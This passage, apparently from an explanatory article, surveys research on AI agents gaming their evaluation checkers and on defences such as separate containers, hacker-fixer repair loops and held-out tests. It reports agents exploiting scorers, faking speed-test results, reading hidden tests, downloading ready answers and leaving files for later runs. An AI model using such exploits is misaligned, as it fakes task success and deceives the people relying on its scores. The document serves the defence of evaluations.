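Every run should also start in a new container. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute about an agent that left behind instructions and files, then found and used them in later runs.

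Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, compared the scores that agents could see with an independent rerun on held-out data. They allowed the agents to game the visible scorer and confirmed 505 cases of gaming. The rerun flagged 467 of them (92%), but this may overstate its detection rate because its results helped to confirm the cases. Recomputing a result also does not help when the measure itself is wrong.

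Separation takes computing time, and someone has to decide which files to copy. Legitimate solutions fail if a file they need is left out, but copying too many files can let in tests the model has altered.

### Four simple measures

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step work such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, and the prompt didn't mention evaluation or cheating. The share of runs in which the model used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

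Thaman then added four protections, separately and together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with strict parsing | 3.8% | 41.5% |
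| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% before to 82.8% after. If each of the four protections had cut the rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the rate would have fallen to 1.3%, so the combined result is only slightly better than the separate results imply.

Part of the reduction follows from the definition of an exploit, because Thaman's monitor counts reading a certain folder of grading data as one, and the hardened environment has no such folder. Removing the folder is still a good idea, but the lower rate doesn't mean the models became less inclined to look for shortcuts. On harder versions of the tasks that kept the same shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, although that increase is too small to be significant by itself.

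### Loops that attack and repair a checker

Nobody can list every weakness in advance, so several groups now have models search for them. Zhong and colleagues told three models to pass tasks from five command-line collections without solving them. Without seeing the checkers' source code, the models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). This is the share of tasks a determined agent could game, not the share agents game in normal use. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers report 3,632 gamed runs, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks that appear in more than one collection.

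The *hacker-fixer loop* uses three agents. The hacker reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the checker to reject that exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

The best results come from KernelBench, a set of tasks that require fast and correct programs for graphics processors. After Gemini 3 Flash repaired the tasks' shared checker, the success rate of attacks fell from 76% to zero for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. Zhong and colleagues tested the checker on only one task, however. They also collected the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the checker, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the repairs.

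The loop's final checker also rejected every legitimate solution in the test. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a stored reference solution. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so nobody noticed when a repair blocked the function. After the researchers had the fixer relax the overly strict defences, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, about as many as the original checker, and still stopped every attack.

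On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where a model acted as the solver, the success rate of Gemini's attacks fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. For a task about debugging a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected valid solutions that changed the formula being optimised.

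### Hardening by weaker models

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues moved the checker to a separate container before starting the loop. They also tightened the conditions for keeping a repair: a model reviews each change, stored legitimate solutions must still pass, and a new solver has to complete the task without seeing the checker. GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on Terminal Bench, and stronger models then made new attacks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, as shares of all attempts.

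| Checker | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published hints | Attacks with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Also repaired by the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The container alone stopped most attacks that used published hints, since those hints involved altering the machine. It hardly affected attackers who could read the checker's code, because they could look for gaps in what the checker tested. The loop closed some of those gaps for about $1.45 per task, not counting some judge and reviewer calls.

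The repairs can improve a check as well as restrict it. One KernelBench task requires a fast program for averaging large arrays. An attacking program returned correct results during the correctness test and zeros during the speed test. The fixer made the checker test the output of every timed run. Every run had the same input, so the next attack calculated the correct result once and reused it. After the fixer supplied new input for each run, the next three attacks failed.

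The experiment also supports the objection that hardening causes false rejects. Only 71.2% of honest attempts passed without the three safeguards, but with them the pass rate stayed within about two points of the original. Checking repairs against stored solutions alone didn't catch every false reject. One repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed, and only the new solver exposed the problem.

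Some tasks cannot be repaired. One requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside a container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a similar loop that brought the rate of successful hacks close to zero in three rounds when the benchmark was already well designed, though other flaws required a redesign.

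### A blocked route can leave the answer exposed

Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks and found that rerunning an old exploit is a poor test of a repair. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair hid the protected code from the version history, and the old exploit failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, they ran another set of attempts. No agent reached the protected material, and one solved the task honestly.

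In another task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded an existing description, each from a different repository, so Luo and colleagues blocked all network access rather than a single address. Each model then had three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, and the other eight attempts failed.

One pass in nine was honest, so the task is still possible, but scores will fall once the shortcuts are removed. Three repairs are too few to show how often a fix leaves another shortcut open, but they do show why a team should let agents search for one again after each fix.

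### How much the model should learn from a rejection

Detailed feedback that helps an honest model correct its work can also help a dishonest one refine its exploit. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, models explicitly tried to get gamed results past a panel of model reviewers. Over five rounds, they succeeded in 20.3% of 79 pairings of model and task when they received only a generic rejection, and in 40.5% when they received the verdict, the reasons and a history of earlier attempts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the history. The reviewers were also models, so a mechanical check might give different results.

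The trade-off can be milder for models with ordinary instructions. In ImpossibleBench, feedback on repeated submissions raised both gaming and honest success by only a few percentage points.

A pipeline can give the model more detail from some checks than from others. The model can see complete error messages from the compiler and the visible tests, but only a pass or fail from the held-out tests. *NatureBench* (2026), which compares agents' results with published research, provides feedback between these two levels of detail. It keeps its evaluator and correct answers in a service outside the agent's container, and the agent receives scores but can't access either directly.

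Keeping a checker's source code secret is fragile protection, though. Opus 5 succeeded against the hardened Terminal Bench checkers 12.1% of the time without their source code and 63.1% of the time with it. A team that relies on hidden code has to assume it may leak through a public repository or a model's training data. Tests with new random inputs hold up better when their code is known, and a proof kernel can be entirely public.

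### Logging changes when models repair the checkers

A score can change because the model changed or because the checker did. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grading program that examined only conversations that ended in certain ways and recorded the rest as failures. Correcting this raised one agent system's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43. In another case, regrading the same recorded runs moved scores on telephone-support tasks by as much as 82 points, partly because the new grading environment lacked some of the tools. Logging every change to the checker, with its author, reason and version, makes such shifts traceable, but someone has to read the log and rerun old results after a change.

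Logs matter more now that models write and repair checkers. During the KernelBench repairs, a model repairing one checker noticed, unprompted, that a defence was blocking legitimate programs, and it narrowed the defence. Two rounds later, an automatic update had copied the stricter defence back from other tasks, and the checker again rejected all legitimate programs. A log would show when this happened, but preventing it would also require storing a legitimate program that every new version of the checker must accept.

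Zeng and colleagues used models for almost every role, including judging whether an attack was genuine. Testing against models from three developers reduces but doesn't remove the risk that all of them overlook the same weakness. It is safest to treat a model's repair as a proposal. The model that the checker will judge should not be able to approve it.

### A layered pipeline for one code change

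Suppose the shop with the refund rule wants to count its 30 days from delivery instead of purchase, and an agent will change the code. The payments team owns the specification, a platform team runs the machines, and a separate tester writes the held-out tests.

| Order | Step | Who controls it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the request, examples and visible tests | Payments team | A specification weakened to suit the code |
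| 2 | Let the agent work without later version history, using approved packages | Platform team | Copied answers, invented packages |
| 3 | Stop the agent's processes and copy the permitted source files to a new container | Platform team | Altered test runners and forged results |
| 4 | Compile the code, check types and scan for security weaknesses | Platform team | Type errors, disabled checks, known weaknesses |
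| 5 | Run the visible tests | Payments team | Regressions |
| 6 | Run the held-out tests | Tester | Misreadings, code written for visible cases |
| 7 | Have a model from another developer review the change | Platform team | Special cases, unnecessary changes |
| 8 | Decide whether to merge | Payments engineer | Gaps in the request |

The payments team's examples include an order bought 40 days ago and delivered 12 days ago, which qualifies for a refund. The team corrects any old tests that count the refund period from purchase, since the agent can't edit them. The agent may write its own tests, but they don't affect whether its work passes.

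*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has several safeguards to protect its grading from the agent being tested. It copies the grading criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends. It also compares the grader's fingerprint with that of the released version and records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages.

The quick checks come next, so most faulty code fails within seconds. The held-out tests run late because every pass or fail result reveals a little about them. One of these tests changes only the purchase date of an order and checks that the refund decision stays the same.

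Suppose the agent's code uses the purchase date whenever the carrier has recorded no delivery. All the visible tests include a delivery date, so the code passes them, but it fails the held-out test. The agent learns only that a test of refund decisions failed. If it can't find the cause, the case goes to the payments engineer, who sees that the request didn't cover missing delivery dates.

The engineer has to decide what the shop wants, because no checker can. If the engineer chooses to send such orders to a clerk, the team adds that rule to the specification and the agent tries again. If the engineer prefers to use the purchase date, the held-out test is wrong and the tester has to correct it. The log records the decision in both cases.

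The model reviewer reads the code and the test results. It can send a suspicious change to the engineer, but it can't overrule a failed check or approve the merge. If the agent proposes a change to a test or a checker setting, the pipeline sends that change separately to the check's owner. Until the owner accepts it, the agent's code has to pass the old version of the check.
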